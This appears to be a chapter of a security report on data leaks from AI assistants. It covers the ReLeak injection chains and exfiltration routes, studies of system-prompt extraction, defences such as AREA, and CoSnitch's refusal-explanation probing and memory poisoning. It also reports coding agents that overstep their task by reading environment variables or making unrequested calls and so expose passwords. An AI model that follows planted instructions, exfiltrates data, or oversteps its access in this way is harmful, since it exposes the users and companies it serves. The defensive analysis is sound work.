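On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak published three more zero-click chains against Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The researchers now worked as Cato AI Labs, after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. All three chains began as EchoLeak had, with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft had changed its defences since EchoLeak, but Copilot could still treat instructions in untrusted text as part of its task, according to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*. Microsoft's protections against planted instructions stopped none of the three chains.

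After that, each chain sent the data out through a different channel. These channels are E1, E2 and E3 in the general leak formula.

E1 (CVE-2026-124115) used a picture that loaded through Bing. Copilot put private data into the picture's address, the employee's browser requested the picture automatically, and Microsoft's servers passed the data to an outside server. Antipov notes the similarity to SearchLeak, which had required a click. The failed assumption was again that a request to Bing would stay with Bing.

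E2 was a file saved by Copilot, which can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and store them in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. The researchers got it to save a document containing a link with private data in the address. Storage services commonly process new files automatically, for example to prepare previews, and during this processing Microsoft's servers followed the link, which sent the data out. In the researchers' tests, this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the document. This flaw is CVE-2026-124132.

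Fixing E2 requires either preventing the background process from contacting outside addresses or removing such addresses from the files Copilot writes. The browser's allowlist could not have stopped E2 because the employee's browser did not make the request, and checking only the reply could not have stopped it because the data was in the file.

E3 was a program run in Copilot's code interpreter, a tool that runs short programs written by the model, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The interpreter runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave these sandboxes, but the researchers got past the restriction and sent data straight to an outside server. Because the isolation had failed, E3 did not need a trusted service to forward the data, as E1 and E2 did. Microsoft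 initially gave this flaw, CVE-2026-78501, a score of 7.4 and later raised it to 8.6.

The broken promise may also matter to companies that build their own agents with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, since they can give those agents the code interpreter. Nobody has confirmed that those agents had the flaw, but a developer who had read the documentation would have had good reason to treat this channel as closed and relax other safeguards.

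Cato reported the three chains to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft repaired the code interpreter on 17 September, the file channel on 11 November and the Bing channel on 15 November, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The first repair took between 28 and 50 days, and the last between 87 and 109. From 17 September to 11 November, an attacker who knew of all three channels could no longer use E3 but could still use E1 and E2. The formula remained true until the last channel closed, 59 days after the first.

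### The three cases side by side

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| How the attacker's text got in | An email that Copilot retrieved | A microsoft.com link containing a request | An email that Copilot retrieved |
| What the victim had to do | Ask an ordinary question | Click once | Ask an ordinary question |
| Safeguards that failed | Injection classifier, link filter, browser allowlist | Link checks, output cleaner, browser allowlist | Injection classifier, browser allowlist, sandbox isolation |
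| How the data got out | A picture request through Teams | A picture request through Bing | A picture request through Bing, a link in a saved file, or a program in the sandbox |
| CVSS score | 9.3 | 6.5 or 7.5 | 8.6 for the sandbox flaw; no confirmed public scores for the others |
| Repaired | May 2025 | By mid-June 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

In four of the table's five channels for sending data out, a Microsoft service contacted the attacker's server on someone else's behalf. Teams did this once, Bing twice, and the file-processing system once. The fifth channel, the sandbox flaw, did not require a service to do this.

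These services are confused deputies, like the language model. Bing can reach any public website, and the allowlist lets the browser reach Bing. Both permissions are reasonable, since Bing has to fetch pictures to show them in search results and a Microsoft product has good reason to use Microsoft's search engine. But together they let the browser reach any public website through Bing, which the allowlist was meant to prevent.

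The people who manage these permissions may well work in different teams. Whoever writes Copilot's allowlist wants to know whether Bing is trustworthy, and it is, in the sense that Microsoft runs it and it doesn't steal data. They would have found the flaw by asking whether a stranger can choose the address that Bing contacts next. To answer that, a reviewer has to know how each service on the list behaves, and check again whenever one gains a new feature.

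A company that monitored its own network for connections to suspicious sites would probably have seen nothing unusual. In the Bing and Teams cases, the employee's computer contacted only Microsoft. In the file case, the transfer took place entirely between Microsoft's servers and the attacker's.

This also affects how much weight to give the lack of known attacks. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. It was best placed to look, because the data would have passed through its systems, but outsiders can't check how thoroughly it looked. WinBuzzer found no public evidence that SearchLeak was being exploited when it was disclosed. Cato said it knew of no real ReLeak attacks or affected customers when it published, but it cannot search Microsoft's logs, so its statement is weaker evidence. It is reasonable to believe that nobody used these chains widely, but one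 careful theft could have gone unnoticed.

### Has there been too little progress?

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year after EchoLeak. The record supports part of this complaint, but Cato sells products that protect companies' AI systems, so it benefits if customers think the built-in protections are inadequate.

Microsoft seems to have handled individual reports fairly well. It fixed every published chain before the details came out, and it did so on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install an update. None of the three chains that Cato reported in 2026 used EchoLeak's route through Teams. Cato's researchers had to find other ways to get data out, and they used AI agents to generate test cases and analyse Copilot's refusals. Three new chains from a skilled team with such help don't prove that Copilot had become easier to attack than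 in 2025.

Copilot had also gained useful features, creating files and running programs, that each gave an attacker another possible way to extract data. Microsoft could therefore have improved its existing safeguards and still ended the year with more open channels than before.

Cato's complaint is strongest when it concerns what gets into Copilot, because an outsider's email could direct Copilot in January 2025 and still could in August 2026. But if David C of the National Cyber Security Centre is right that current models cannot enforce a boundary between instructions and data, Microsoft could not have removed this weakness with a better classifier. Cato is right that the weakness remained, but that is poor evidence that Microsoft wasn't trying to fix it.

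The weakness in Bing is harder to excuse, because a service that forwards requests is conventional software, and programmers can restrict where it sends them with fixed rules that no wording can bypass. EchoLeak had shown the danger of such services by June 2025. A year later, SearchLeak showed that Bing was such a service, and Microsoft fixed that attack chain. Within about ten weeks of SearchLeak's publication, Cato had reported a similar route through Bing, which stayed open until 15 November. The June fix may have closed only the path that Varonis had found, or Bing may have had a second service with the same weakness. Either way, Microsoft had not yet made sure that the services on Copilot's allowlist could not forward data to outsiders.

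## What does a recoverable system prompt give away?

Before building the Copilot chains, the researchers had to work out how Copilot handled mail, links and files. Anyone attacking an agent has to do similar groundwork, and a copy of the system prompt can save much of it, because operators use the prompt to describe tools, workflows and rules. In the clinic example, the prompt saved the attacker time but opened no path to patients' records. How much a real prompt gives away depends on what its author put in it.

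### 1,200 applications on six platforms

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms where developers publish assistants. (This is a different team from the one that planted instructions in web pages for ChatGPT.) The platforms were OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and similar services from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Applications on the GPT Store and Poe consist mostly of a system prompt, while the other four platforms also support tools and workflows. The researchers chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category.

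They invented no new attack. They collected requests that security communities had already published and sent each one to every application ten times.

Deciding what counted as a leak was harder because the real prompts are not public. When a developer had given contact details, the researchers asked whether the text was genuine. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten repeats produced text with the same meaning and two researchers independently accepted it. Repetition is weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation because a model could produce the same plausible but false prompt several times. A few of these leaks may therefore be false.

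By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked. The rates on the six platforms, which the researchers anonymised, ranged from 81% to 93.5%.

About 52% of the 1,064 leaking applications, or about 553, had an instruction in the prompt not to disclose it. This doesn't prove that such instructions are useless, because the researchers couldn't read the prompts that stayed hidden and so couldn't count the instructions that worked. But even if all 136 applications that kept their prompts hidden had such an instruction, about 80% of the applications with one (553 of 689) would still have leaked.

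### What the leaked prompts contained

Every leaked prompt revealed the application's task and operating rules, which is enough for someone to copy the application. Far fewer contained more sensitive information. The counts below were calculated by applying the published percentages to the 1,064 leaks.

| Content | Share of leaked prompts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% | 54 |
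| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data, such as phone numbers and home addresses | 2.9% | 31 |
| Credentials and other access details | 1.6% | 17 |
| Rules for defending the model against attacks | 0.8% | 9 |

In the second branch of the leak formula, P (a recoverable prompt) was true for nearly nine in ten applications. K (a usable credential in that prompt) was true for at most 17 applications, because the category also includes private service addresses and system identifiers, which don't always give access to anything. A leaked prompt is therefore embarrassing or commercially awkward for most operators and an immediate breach for a few.

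One of the few was a popular travel planner, whose developer had put a key for the mapping service Amap into the prompt so that the assistant could plan routes. Anyone who recovered the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after Yang and colleagues reported the problem.

The researchers contacted 368 developers in all. Many were surprised because they had expected their prompts to be private, which is probably why some had included their own phone numbers. Some developers later removed personal information or cancelled exposed keys.

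The defence rules are rarer but could affect more people. Most of these cases came from a single platform, and the exposed text described when the underlying model should refuse a request and how to recognise an attack. Someone who reads those rules can write requests that avoid them, and might be able to reuse those requests on other applications with the same rules.

### Do newer models keep the secret?

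An application's developer can usually choose a model but not modify it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes Nevan, a project that compared 363 models listed on OpenRouter as of 6 October 2026. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

Each model received the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character string and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to extract the string. Only an exact copy counted as a leak, so nobody had to judge vague answers. Once a model had revealed the string, the agent moved on to the models that hadn't.

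The agent got the string from 296 models, or 82% of the list. Excluding 17 models that couldn't be tested, for instance because they produced only audio, the share was 86%. Most of the successful requests looked like routine text tasks and didn't explicitly mention the secret. Developers who rely on a rule against disclosure assume that the model will recognise a request for disclosure, but the tested models often failed to do so.

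The 82% and the 89% from the six platforms are close but measure different things. Yang and colleagues sent a fixed set of public requests to finished applications with real prompts. The Nevan agent adapted its requests after each refusal, but its targets were bare models protecting a meaningless string. A model might protect a recognisable bank card number more carefully. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of 14,904 custom GPTs, the kind of application in OpenAI's store, which found that 92.2% would reveal their prompts.

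The study's most encouraging result is that 50 models did not reveal the string. They include many of the newest flagship models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7. Slightly older models from the same companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5, revealed it. Late in the project, the researcher and the agent held about 2,700 further conversations, mostly with models that had not yet revealed the string, and obtained it from only one more model.

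Newer models from the leading companies therefore seem to protect a prompt better, though the improvement isn't steady. GPT-5 did not reveal the string, but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did. The models that didn't reveal it were tested only against the methods the agent tried, so other methods might still work. Many operators also choose older or cheaper models, which the study shows are much more likely to fail.

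### Why an instruction not to disclose often fails

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause inside three small open models, two from Meta's Llama family and one from the French company Mistral. Each time a language model computes the next token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much the token contributes to the result. The model first computes a score z for each earlier token, which is higher when the token is a better match for what the model is about to produce. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

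aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponentials widen gaps between scores. A token that scores 5 gets more than seven times the weight of one that scores 3.

The researchers measured how attention divided between the instruction against disclosure and the attacker's request:

Defence share = D / (D + A)

D is the average attention on the instruction's tokens, and A is the average on the request's tokens. The researchers ran 200,000 tests on each model, combining 10 system prompts, 100 versions of the instruction and 200 attacks. The defence share tended to be lower in successful attacks, starting with the first token of the reply. They call this shift "attention drift".

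They explain it in two steps. A model that is answering a request is producing text related to that request, so the request's tokens match slightly better and get slightly higher scores. Softmax then enlarges the difference. They derive an approximation for the request's advantage per token:

A / D ≈ exp(μ_A − μ_D) × (ρ_A / ρ_D)

Here ρ is the share of tokens with a score of zero or more, and μ is the average of those scores. Tokens with negative scores get so little weight that the approximation omits them.

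The averages the researchers report for successful attacks give an advantage of only about 1.2 on the two Llama models and 1.6 on the Mistral model. These averages alone don't account for cases where the instruction gets almost no attention. They don't refute the explanation either, because an average can hide a few very high scores, which would have a large effect after the exponential step.

It is also unclear how much of the failure is caused by lower attention to the instruction. The lower attention might instead result from whatever makes the model comply. The best evidence that attention plays a causal role comes from a defence the researchers built to shift it back to the instruction.

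### Protection against usefulness

To compare defences, the researchers built LeakBench, a test with 50 realistic system prompts, 200 attacks for each of the three models, and about 5,000 ordinary requests. The ordinary requests matter because a model that refuses everything leaks nothing. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored the replies from 1 to 10, both for how much of the prompt they revealed and for how useful they were. These are the average scores on the newer Llama model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

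| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A plain instruction not to disclose the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Four other changes to the prompt's wording | 5.63 to 7.09 | 7.13 to 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper, which checks replies for signs of a leak | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt with unreadable numbers | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec, which moves the prompt's effect inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 |
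| AREA, the researchers' own defence | 1.40 | 7.13 |

Changes of wording kept the assistant useful but protected little. PromptObfuscation and SysVec stopped almost all leakage because they removed the readable prompt from the context. Their replacements only approximated the prompt, and the assistants lost some of the behaviour the original specified. PromptKeeper detects replies whose wording is statistically unusual for the task. It cut leakage much further on the other two models, but it made the assistants much less useful there too, because good answers to open-ended questions also vary.

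Detecting the attacks beforehand didn't work well either. DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, caught only 38.3% of LeakBench's attacks. It looks for text meant to divert the model to another task, and a request to see earlier text may not resemble that.

AREA, short for Attention Re-Anchoring, keeps the original prompt and the instruction against disclosure, and adds a "soft prompt" directly after them. A soft prompt takes up the space of a few tokens, eight by default, but consists of numbers that a training program adjusts instead of words. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

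Total = λ₁ × attention + λ₂ × behaviour + λ₃ × usefulness

The attention penalty is high when the first token of a reply gives the instruction too little attention. The behaviour penalty is high when the model answers an attack with anything except a fixed refusal. The usefulness penalty is high when ordinary answers differ from those of the unprotected assistant. The λs set the relative weights of the penalties.

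Leakage rose when the researchers removed the attention penalty, which suggests that attention plays some causal part. It rose slightly more when they removed the behaviour penalty, so directly training the refusal contributed at least as much.

AREA had the best balance of protection and usefulness on all three models and on larger ones with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the formula for measuring that balance, and an operator who cared only about secrecy would rank the defences differently. Preparing AREA took about nine minutes per prompt. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a platform can use it, but a developer who rents a closed model from another company cannot.

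The researchers then attacked their own defence with requests designed around AREA. These had little success, with leakage scores of 1.0 to 1.3, compared with 6.1 to 7.5 without AREA. A tougher test gave the attacker unrealistic help by selecting the attempts whose replies most closely matched the real prompt. After 90 rounds, the replies were about as close in meaning to the prompt as those of an unprotected assistant, though they were mostly paraphrases. This partly protects a company that wants to keep its exact wording secret, but a paraphrase may be enough for an attacker who wants to know which tools exist.

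### Where a leaked prompt has led

Yang and colleagues cite two earlier cases as evidence that a leaked prompt can enable worse attacks, but one case supports this claim much better than the other.

The weaker case is CVE-2024-5184, a flaw in EmailGPT, a browser extension that helped people write messages in Gmail. Alshehri's *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory* (2024) and NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* (2024) both report that a user could make the service reveal its built-in system prompt or follow the user's own instructions. These are two results of one flaw, and neither source shows the first leading to the second. An attacker could learn what the operator had written and, separately, run up the operator's bill, because EmailGPT paid for each request to OpenAI. The service's design relied on users sending only drafts and writing requests. Alshehri's employer, the security company Black Duck, tried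 three times to reach the developers, got no answer and advised people to remove the software.

The prompt did help with Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. *Hijacking Windsurf*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, explains that its author always starts with a product's system prompt, to see which tools a planted instruction might use. Windsurf's prompt listed a tool for reading web pages, and the agent could run it without asking the user. The tool's designers had treated reading as harmless, but a request for a web page can also send data out.

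In the researcher's demonstration, an instruction hidden in a source-code file made the agent send out the contents of a file where developers commonly keep passwords and keys. The developer had only asked the agent to analyse the code.

The prompt was an informing weakness here because it helped the researcher find the tool quickly. The theft itself depended on the agent's access to the keys and on the missing approval step, and hiding the prompt would have left both in place. The researcher also found a second way to send data out, through images loaded from outside servers, and already knew of that weakness from GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. The suggested fixes were to ask the user before contacting an unfamiliar site, to keep an allowlist of trusted sites, and to stop loading images from sites not on the list. Windsurf confirmed receiving the 30 May 2025 report but didn't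 answer later questions. After the details became public about three months later, it said it would work on fixes but gave no date.

The most dramatic account is also the hardest to check. In July 2026, the security company Rein Security said it had found a chain of flaws in a major retailer's shopping assistant, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*. The assistant could fetch outside web pages to compare products. Its chat box had a filter to keep conversations on shopping, but text typed into the search field reached the assistant with weaker checks. Rein says that partway through the chain, its researchers got the assistant to disclose parts of its prompt and information about its tools, which they used to prepare an attack that ran their own code on the systems behind the assistant.

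If that is accurate, the prompt leak helped lead to code execution, which is far more serious than a copied prompt. The mistake was to assume that every request would pass through the chat filter. The fix is to apply the same checks to every input and limit what the assistant's programs can run. But Rein did not name the retailer, citing legal reasons, so nobody outside can confirm any part of its account, including the flaws, the code execution, and the statement that the flaws remained unfixed on 16 July, four months after Rein reported them. Rein also used the findings to argue that companies need more than filters around the model and should monitor what their agents do. Its researchers found Google Maps keys too, but in the traffic between the retailer's phone app and its servers, so those keys are not an example of credentials leaking from a prompt.

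### A secret, a security control or a piece of property?

OWASP's 2025 list warns against treating the system prompt as a secret or a security control. OWASP argues that the real risk lies in the design mistakes behind a leak, not in the disclosure itself. Such mistakes include storing a password in the prompt, or letting the model decide who is an administrator when administrators may change other people's records. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules without seeing its text, by using the application and watching what it refuses.

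Others consider the prompt itself worth protecting. F5's *Module 7*, a training page from a company that sells application security, compares a leaked prompt to leaked source code. Yang and colleagues call prompts a critical form of intellectual property, and two of the six platform companies accepted their reports as medium-severity vulnerabilities. Alshehri lists loss of intellectual property among the effects of the EmailGPT flaw.

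The two sides mostly worry about different losses. A small company whose whole product is a carefully written prompt can lose customers to a copy, even if no private record ever leaks. OWASP's argument doesn't reduce that loss. But hiding a prompt protects it poorly, because a competitor can reconstruct much of it from the assistant's answers. Public collections already hold the prompts of more than 30 AI products, including details of their tools, according to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues. A defence like AREA may be worth using for a company that wants to slow copying down, but it would be a mistake to let any customer's data depend on it.

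The broader entry on "Hidden Context Exposure" came out with OWASP's new list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The security firm Citadelo reports that it ranks eighth, down from seventh. As Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* defines it, the entry also covers a password in a tool description or a retrieved document. Moving a password from the system prompt to either place therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the model can still repeat it.

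### Keep credentials and access decisions out of the prompt

It is safest for designers to assume that users will read the prompt, and so to keep credentials where the model can't read them. In the travel planner, the model only needed to supply a starting point and a destination. The program that runs the route tool could have stored the Amap key and added it to each request after the model had finished. If that program also kept the key out of the results it returned to the model, the key would never have entered the context, and no wording could have made the model reveal it.

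Access decisions belong in ordinary software too. In one of OWASP's examples, a bank chatbot's prompt states that customers may transfer at most $5,000 a day. OWASP warns that someone who learns the limit could get around it, but that can happen only if the model enforces the limit. If the payment system rejects any transfer over the limit, whatever the model requests, the limit is no longer sensitive, and the prompt can still state it so the chatbot can explain it to customers.

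## What do error messages and explained refusals reveal?

Someone who can't recover an agent's system prompt can still learn how the system works by making requests that fail. Ordinary software had this problem long before language models. According to GCVE's *CWE-209*, IBM's risk and compliance software, OpenPages, could return a detailed technical error to the browser, which an attacker could use in further attacks. GCVE, a public database, lists 988 vulnerabilities of the same type.

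The type takes its name from *CWE-209*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software flaws. The entry covers any error message that includes sensitive information about a program's environment, users or data. Many such messages are only informing weaknesses. For example, an error that gives the full path of a settings file shows an attacker where the file is but doesn't give access to it.

Other error messages enable a leak when combined with another weakness. In one case that MITRE lists, a program ran with high privileges and let users choose a file for it to process. If a user chose a restricted file, the program couldn't parse it and produced an error message that leaked the file's contents. The excessive privilege gave the program access to private records (R in the leak formula), and the error message was the outward channel. MITRE calls this a composite, so removing either weakness would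 have stopped the leak.

Databases and programming languages often produce their own error messages, and the programmer can't directly control the wording. The standard remedy is therefore to catch every error inside the program, show the outsider a generic notice and record the details in an internal log. MITRE adds that passwords should never go into the log, because an attacker may read it.

Even a bare error message can leak information if it varies from case to case. MITRE mentions blog software whose error messages let a visitor work out which usernames existed. The same mistake would be worse in the clinic's booking assistant. If the assistant replied "no such patient" to one name and "access denied" to another, anyone with an account could find out who attends the clinic without opening a record.

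### The model also reads the error

An error in an ordinary web application can reach the user and the staff who read the logs. In an agent, it can also reach the model, because the software commonly returns a failed tool's error as the tool's result. The error then usually stays in the model's context for the rest of the conversation.

A model that receives an error message may repeat it to the user. Even if a designer stops the app from displaying raw errors, their contents can still appear on the screen when the model uses them to explain why it couldn't complete a request. If the model paraphrases the error, a filter that looks for the usual format of a technical error will miss it. The designer had assumed that errors could reach the user only through the part of the program that displays them.

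The model may also act on the error. When an ordinary program can't find a file, it either stops or does whatever its programmer wrote for that situation. In an agent, the model chooses the next step and can use any tool it has, so it may look for the file elsewhere. This persistence is a large part of what makes agents useful, but it also means nobody has decided in advance where the agent will look.

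### The missing configuration file

Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reported on 22 November that a coding assistant had leaked live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant couldn't find its configuration file, which holds a program's settings, so it read all the environment variables on the computer instead. These are named values that the operating system passes to programs, and they often include keys and passwords. The exposed secrets included passwords for production systems, meaning the ones in real use, and access tokens for HR systems.

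The assistant had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. Udinmwen links this to agents' lack of institutional memory. A new session normally starts with a fresh context, so a developer's warning in one session has no effect on the next unless the software saves it.

All of this happened without an attacker or planted text. Whether it was strictly a leak depends on who received the passwords. The developer may have been entitled to see them, but if the model ran on another company's servers, the passwords left the machine as soon as they entered the context, and a saved transcript would have kept a copy.

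The account is a news report of one incident, so it is weaker evidence than the technical reports on Copilot. The assistant reportedly admitted the leak, but a model produces an admission the same way it produces any other text, so a record of its tool calls would be better evidence. TechRadar's tags connect the story with NordLayer, which sells AI Scout, a tool for monitoring how staff use AI. Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026) covers that tool. If NordLayer supplied the account, it had a commercial reason to publicise it.

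Similar stories suggest that the behaviour isn't unique to one product. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an agent that needed details of a company's setup on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and used the AWS login already active on the engineer's laptop. The story promotes a product for controlling agents' access. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reports a leak during a narrow repair to garbled text and three button labels. The user had set the agent to accept every action automatically, so it didn't need approval for a step unrelated to the repair.

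A shorter error message would not have prevented the November leak, because the assistant only had to learn that a file was missing, and an error message can hardly reveal less than that. The failed assumption was that a missing file would end the task. The surrounding software could stop the agent when a required file is missing and ask the developer for it. A stronger fix is to keep live passwords off any machine where the agent can read them.

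The stronger repair is hard in practice. *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) explains that developers commonly keep settings, including keys, in a local file that the program loads when it starts. Ideally these would be test keys that give access to nothing important, but small outside services often have no test mode, so developers use the real keys. The security consultancy SRLabs, in *hacking ai agent*, adds that AI applications need unusually many credentials, for documents, calendars and logins, so one dump of a machine's variables can expose systems far beyond the application.

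### CoSnitch: refusals that explained the system

A refusal is also a kind of error message, since it tells the user that a request failed and often why. MITRE advises against revealing in an error message how the program detected the problem, because attackers can use this to refine their next attempt. Designers of conventional software can follow this advice when they write the messages, but a chatbot composes most of its refusals as it goes, and explaining a refusal usually makes it more helpful.

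Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) shows how much such explanations can give away. CoSnitch is a set of flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. TechRadar lists it as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026, 230 to 260 days later. The slowest ReLeak repair took less than half as long. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch.

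The researchers asked Copilot whether a link could make it carry out a request the user had not submitted. Copilot replied that this was impossible and gave technical reasons. When the researchers asked about those reasons, its answers gradually described how that part of the system worked. In one refusal, Copilot mentioned an undocumented feature that the researchers had not asked about. It described what the feature had once done and listed the protections that it said had since disabled it. The researchers tried the feature, and it still worked.

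Varonis calls this technique "meta-hacking" and writes that Copilot exposed the weakness during normal use. That is an exaggeration, because Varonis's own account describes researchers who deliberately kept probing. But they needed only their own conversations with Copilot and no special access.

Copilot's explanation helped the researchers even though it was wrong on the most important point, since the protections had not disabled the feature. A model's description of its own system can be outdated or invented, which may mislead a customer who relies on it, but an attacker can test the description and loses only a few minutes if it is false.

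Varonis lists three flaws behind CoSnitch:

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | A suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| A link could submit a request as soon as the page loaded | The feature that allowed this was disabled | Remove the feature from the server |
| Copilot could put private data into a web address and then fetch that address | Only the user would direct Copilot to search connected accounts | Fetch only addresses that the user supplied in full |
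| A web page that Copilot summarised could add instructions to its long-term memory | Text from a page is only material to summarise | Ask the user before saving anything that comes from a page |

Normally, a link to Copilot Personal could only fill in the request box, and the user still had to press Enter. The undocumented feature bypassed this safeguard, which would have stopped SearchLeak, the one-click attack on the business version of Copilot. After the click, the request ran to completion even if the victim closed the tab immediately. In one test, the researchers got Copilot to retrieve an email containing a plaintext password from a connected Gmail account.

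With the memory flaw, Copilot would read the planted instruction at the start of every later conversation until the user found it in the settings and deleted it. Changing the password or cancelling all logins, which are standard responses to a break-in, would not remove it. Varonis says such an instruction could tell Copilot to forward its output or play down a security warning.

The flaws fit the leak formula like this:

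Leak = (U1 or U2) and R and E

The link that submits a request, Copilot's access to the connected accounts, and the page-fetching tool were enough for the one-click theft. The attack did not need the memory flaw, but blocking only the link would have left an instruction saved in memory as another way to get instructions to the model.

Varonis says that each of the three flaws in CoSnitch was serious on its own, so CoSnitch is not a pure example of minor flaws adding up. The minor weakness was Copilot's habit of explaining its refusals, which isn't on Varonis's list. It was an informing weakness, because the three flaws would still have been there for someone else to find if Copilot had refused in a single sentence.

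### How much work an explanation saves

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why explanations matter to an attacker. Suppose that one of N possible approaches works, and the attacker doesn't know which. If every failure produces the same bare refusal, each attempt rules out one approach, and the attacker needs on average

(N + 1) / 2

attempts. If each refusal comes with an explanation that rules out half of the remaining approaches, the attacker needs only about

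log₂ N

attempts. For 1,000 approaches, that is about 500 attempts against 10. Real explanations don't divide the possibilities so neatly, and some are false, but even a much less informative explanation would save a lot of work. It would also make a cap on the number of attempts less effective, since a limit of 50 a day would delay the first attacker by more than a week and the second by nothing.

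It is hard to say how much time the explanations saved Varonis. The company says its researchers did not have to reverse-engineer the flaw by working out the feature from the software itself. But Varonis had found other Copilot flaws that began with a click on a genuine link, so its researchers might have found this one without the explanations. The explanations would probably have helped a less experienced attacker more.

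Varonis doesn't explain where Copilot got its information about the feature, and the repair depends on the source. If the information was in the system prompt or in internal documents that Copilot could search, Microsoft could remove it from the context. If the model had learned it in training, perhaps from old web pages, removing documents would not help.

It is also not publicly known how Microsoft fixed the flaws. TechRadar speculated that Microsoft had told Copilot not to explain how its protections work. That instruction alone would be a poor fix, because models often fail to keep something secret when told to, as the tests of system prompts showed. It would also leave the feature available to anyone who already knew about it.

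### Error hygiene for an agent

Error hygiene means telling outsiders only that an error occurred and keeping the details in internal logs. In an agent, the designer has to treat the model as an outsider too, because anything the model reads may end up in a reply or in other data the agent sends out.

The model still needs to know what it can do next. A fixed error code can tell it this without describing the system. The clinic's lookup tool might use codes like these:

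| What went wrong | What the log records | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| The database did not respond | Server, query, time and an incident number | "Temporary failure, retry once", with the incident number |
| The date had the wrong format | The date received and the rule it broke | "Invalid date, use day-month-year" |
| The patient has no such appointment | The request and the patient's account | "Not found" |
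| The appointment belongs to someone else | The request, both accounts and an alert for staff | "Not found" |

The last two failures share a code so that nobody can use the assistant to discover other people's appointments. The incident number lets a patient report a problem and lets staff find the full record without the patient or the model seeing it. The software that runs the tool has to translate the raw error before the model receives it, because an error sent to the model with an instruction to summarise it politely is already in the context.

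Successful results need the same care, since a tool can return a password in an ordinary answer. Software between the tool and the model can search each result for the operator's own keys and replace them with a placeholder. This works well for a key that the operator knows about and that appears unaltered, but much less well for something like the password in the CoSnitch email, which was ordinary words and characters in a private message. Keeping the key out of the tool's output is safer. Dodds (2026), in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents*, argues for keeping keys out of the model's context altogether, as the travel planner could have done with its map key. Kody, which published the essay on its blog, sells a service that does this.

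Logs can leak too. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves the commands a developer has approved in a file so that it doesn't ask again. Some of those commands contained passwords or keys, and developers had published the file with their code. They presumably thought the file was private, if they knew about it at all. Tools should therefore remove secrets before saving a record as well as before showing it to the model. If an agent can read its own logs, the designer should also limit which ones it can open. Otherwise, the agent can read details there that the designer kept out of its context.

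A refusal can state a rule without revealing how the system enforces it. The bank chatbot in OWASP's example can safely tell customers the transfer limit, as long as the payment system enforces it. Customers don't need to know which component checks the amount, what it's called or which older feature it replaced. Ordinary software that blocks an action can return a fixed message without these details, but when the model decides to refuse, the operator can only instruct it to leave them out and should expect that instruction to fail sometimes.

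### What a terse error costs

MITRE acknowledges that an error message can be too cryptic as well as too detailed. A cryptic message confuses users of ordinary software, and in an agent it may also cause the task to fail. If the message identifies a wrongly formatted date, the model can correct the date and try again. If the message reports only that the lookup failed, the model may repeat the mistake, tell the patient that no appointments exist, or start looking elsewhere. Looking elsewhere caused trouble in the November incident, so an error message with too little detail can also create a security problem.

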